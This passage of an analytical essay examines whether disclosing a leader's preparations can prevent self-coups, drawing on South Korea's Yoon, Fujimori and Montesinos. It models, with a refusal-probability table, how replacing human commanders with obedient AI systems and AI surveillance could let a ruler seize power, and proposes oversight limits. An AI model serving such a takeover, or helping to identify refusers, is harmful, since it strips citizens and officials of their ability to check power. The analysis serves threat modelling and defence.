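The case also offers little evidence about disclosing secrets, because Yoon announced martial law himself. But he did hide part of the preparation. In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If legislators had learned of the drone flights and their purpose in time, they could have challenged him before any troops moved.

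Yoon also received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection and has appealed. The court in the drone case sentenced his former defence minister to 23 years and his counterintelligence chief to ten. These sentences could influence the next crisis, because South Korean officers now know that obeying a president can also lead to prison.

### When leaders seize power openly

Like the incumbents in Zhu's study, most elected leaders who try to seize more power succeed. Coup researchers John Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and found that more than four in five succeeded. In Asia Times, they cite President Kais Saied of Tunisia, who dismissed parliament and the judiciary in 2021 and was still in power more than three years later. South Korea had successful self-coups in 1972 and 1980. Fujimori's self-coup came in 1992, eight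 years before the tape brought him down.

Chin and Wright say that self-coups mostly fail when military and party leaders defect. This is consistent with coordination theory, which allows for both mass refusal and mass obedience and so cannot predict which will follow a disclosure. Disclosure mainly moves people who already want to refuse and are waiting for others to do the same. If most officers like the ruler, it may only show those who want to refuse how few they are.

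Coordination is also harder when a leader moves gradually. Lee's *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy* contrasts Yoon's sudden declaration with the slow crumbling that is more typical of democratic crises today. In 2017, for example, Bolivia's courts let President Evo Morales escape term limits. The change was public, but soldiers had no order to refuse and citizens had no obvious day to protest.

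Coup plotters also use publicity to intimidate. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", which is why its leaders take over broadcasters. Australian Outlook describes how plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them.

An honest disclosure could have the same effect. If an official report revealed that a president personally controlled most of the army's drones, officers might decide that resistance was hopeless. In the example, all five commanders would obey if each one's estimate of how likely the others were to resist fell only from 60% to 50%.

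If the ruler is bluffing, however, an accurate count of his supporters can expose his weakness. Keeping quiet about a ruler who really is strong would not help much either, since officers who resisted without knowing his strength would probably lose. A better report would cover both his strength and his dependence on other people, such as which drones still need human crews or a second person's approval to fire.

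### How automation weakens refusal

AI would weaken the reply from coordination theory, because a broadcast works by changing what commanders expect each other to do, and a machine that always obeys doesn't act on such expectations. The table assumes that the president has replaced some of the five commanders with AI systems loyal to him, that stopping the operation still takes three refusals, and that everyone has seen the proof on television. It gives the chance, from one human commander's point of view, that enough of the others will refuse.

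| Human commanders left | If each other human has a 60% chance of refusing | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 65% | 97% |
| 3 | 36% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

The commanders refuse only if they are 80% sure that refusal will succeed. In the middle column, replacing one of them is enough to make the other four obey, so most of the army's commanders could still be human when refusal stops working. Even when each human is very likely to refuse, the third replacement makes successful refusal impossible. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a president might not need to automate most of an army.

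The objection's third premise would also become more plausible. Citizens can pressure a ruler by refusing to work, but Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes ineffective.

Surveillance makes it harder for enforcers to refuse orders, even before machines replace any of them. Montesinos tapped the phones of allies as well as enemies, and had 25 screens showing hidden-camera footage from places such as Congress and the courts. He also paid people to monitor broadcasts around the clock. AI could monitor far more people at much lower cost and pick out the officers most likely to refuse.

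The 80% requirement assumes that a commander loses four times as much from a failed refusal as he gains from a successful one, and it comes from the same calculation as the deterrence threshold for plotters. If surveillance made punishment more likely and doubled the expected loss, he would need to be 89% sure that a refusal would succeed. The broadcast made the five commanders only 82% sure, so they would all obey.

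Forethought suggests secure communication tools to protect people who organise against a ruler, though it concedes that plotters could use them too. With a public broadcast, nobody needs to send a private message that the government could intercept.

If developers trained government AI models to refuse illegal orders, those refusals could replace some human ones. But copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, so the outcome would depend on how the developer had trained them, and exposing the plot might not change it.

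Disclosure about enforcement should therefore be most valuable while people still do most of the enforcing, and the enforcers themselves are an important audience for it. Forethought notes that a ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters with AI. A general who helps a president build an obedient robot army is helping to build his own replacement, and afterwards he could not make the president keep any promises. If all the generals knew the plan would have this effect, and knew that the others knew it, they would have a shared reason to object early, though a promotion might still tempt each of them.

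### Can early warnings persuade anyone?

Acting early is difficult because the evidence is weakest then. Before a president has replaced many soldiers, disclosure would reveal purchase orders and command charts, which usually have an innocent explanation. Forethought expects that warnings about a rushed military deployment may be easy to dismiss as "theoretical and speculative" when a rival power threatens. Similarly, people in Peru had suspected Montesinos for years before the tape gave them proof. By the time anyone has equally clear proof of an AI-enabled coup, there may be too few human enforcers left to act on it.

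The counterclaim is right that a procurement report will not make officers mutiny, but acting early requires much less of people. A legislator who proposes that two people must approve any domestic use of armed robots risks losing a vote rather than going to prison. If the legislator would lose only as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they would need to be just over 50% sure of enough support, compared with 80% for the commanders. No one would have to prove a plot either, because the rule would bind any president.

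Legislators could make early evidence more persuasive by agreeing in advance on what it would mean. For example, a law could limit the share of armed AI systems that any one person may command and require inspectors to publish that share every year. If the limit were 10% and the figure reached 15%, everyone would see the breach at the same time and know that others had seen it, without having to infer a plot from scattered contracts. Under South Korea's constitution, a majority vote in parliament was a similarly clear signal to soldiers and officials that martial law had to end.

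A president could stay just below a fixed limit while allies commanded the rest, or persuade legislators to raise it by arguing that a rival country was automating faster. That argument might even be correct. But raising the limit would take a public vote, held while officers and officials could still refuse to go along.
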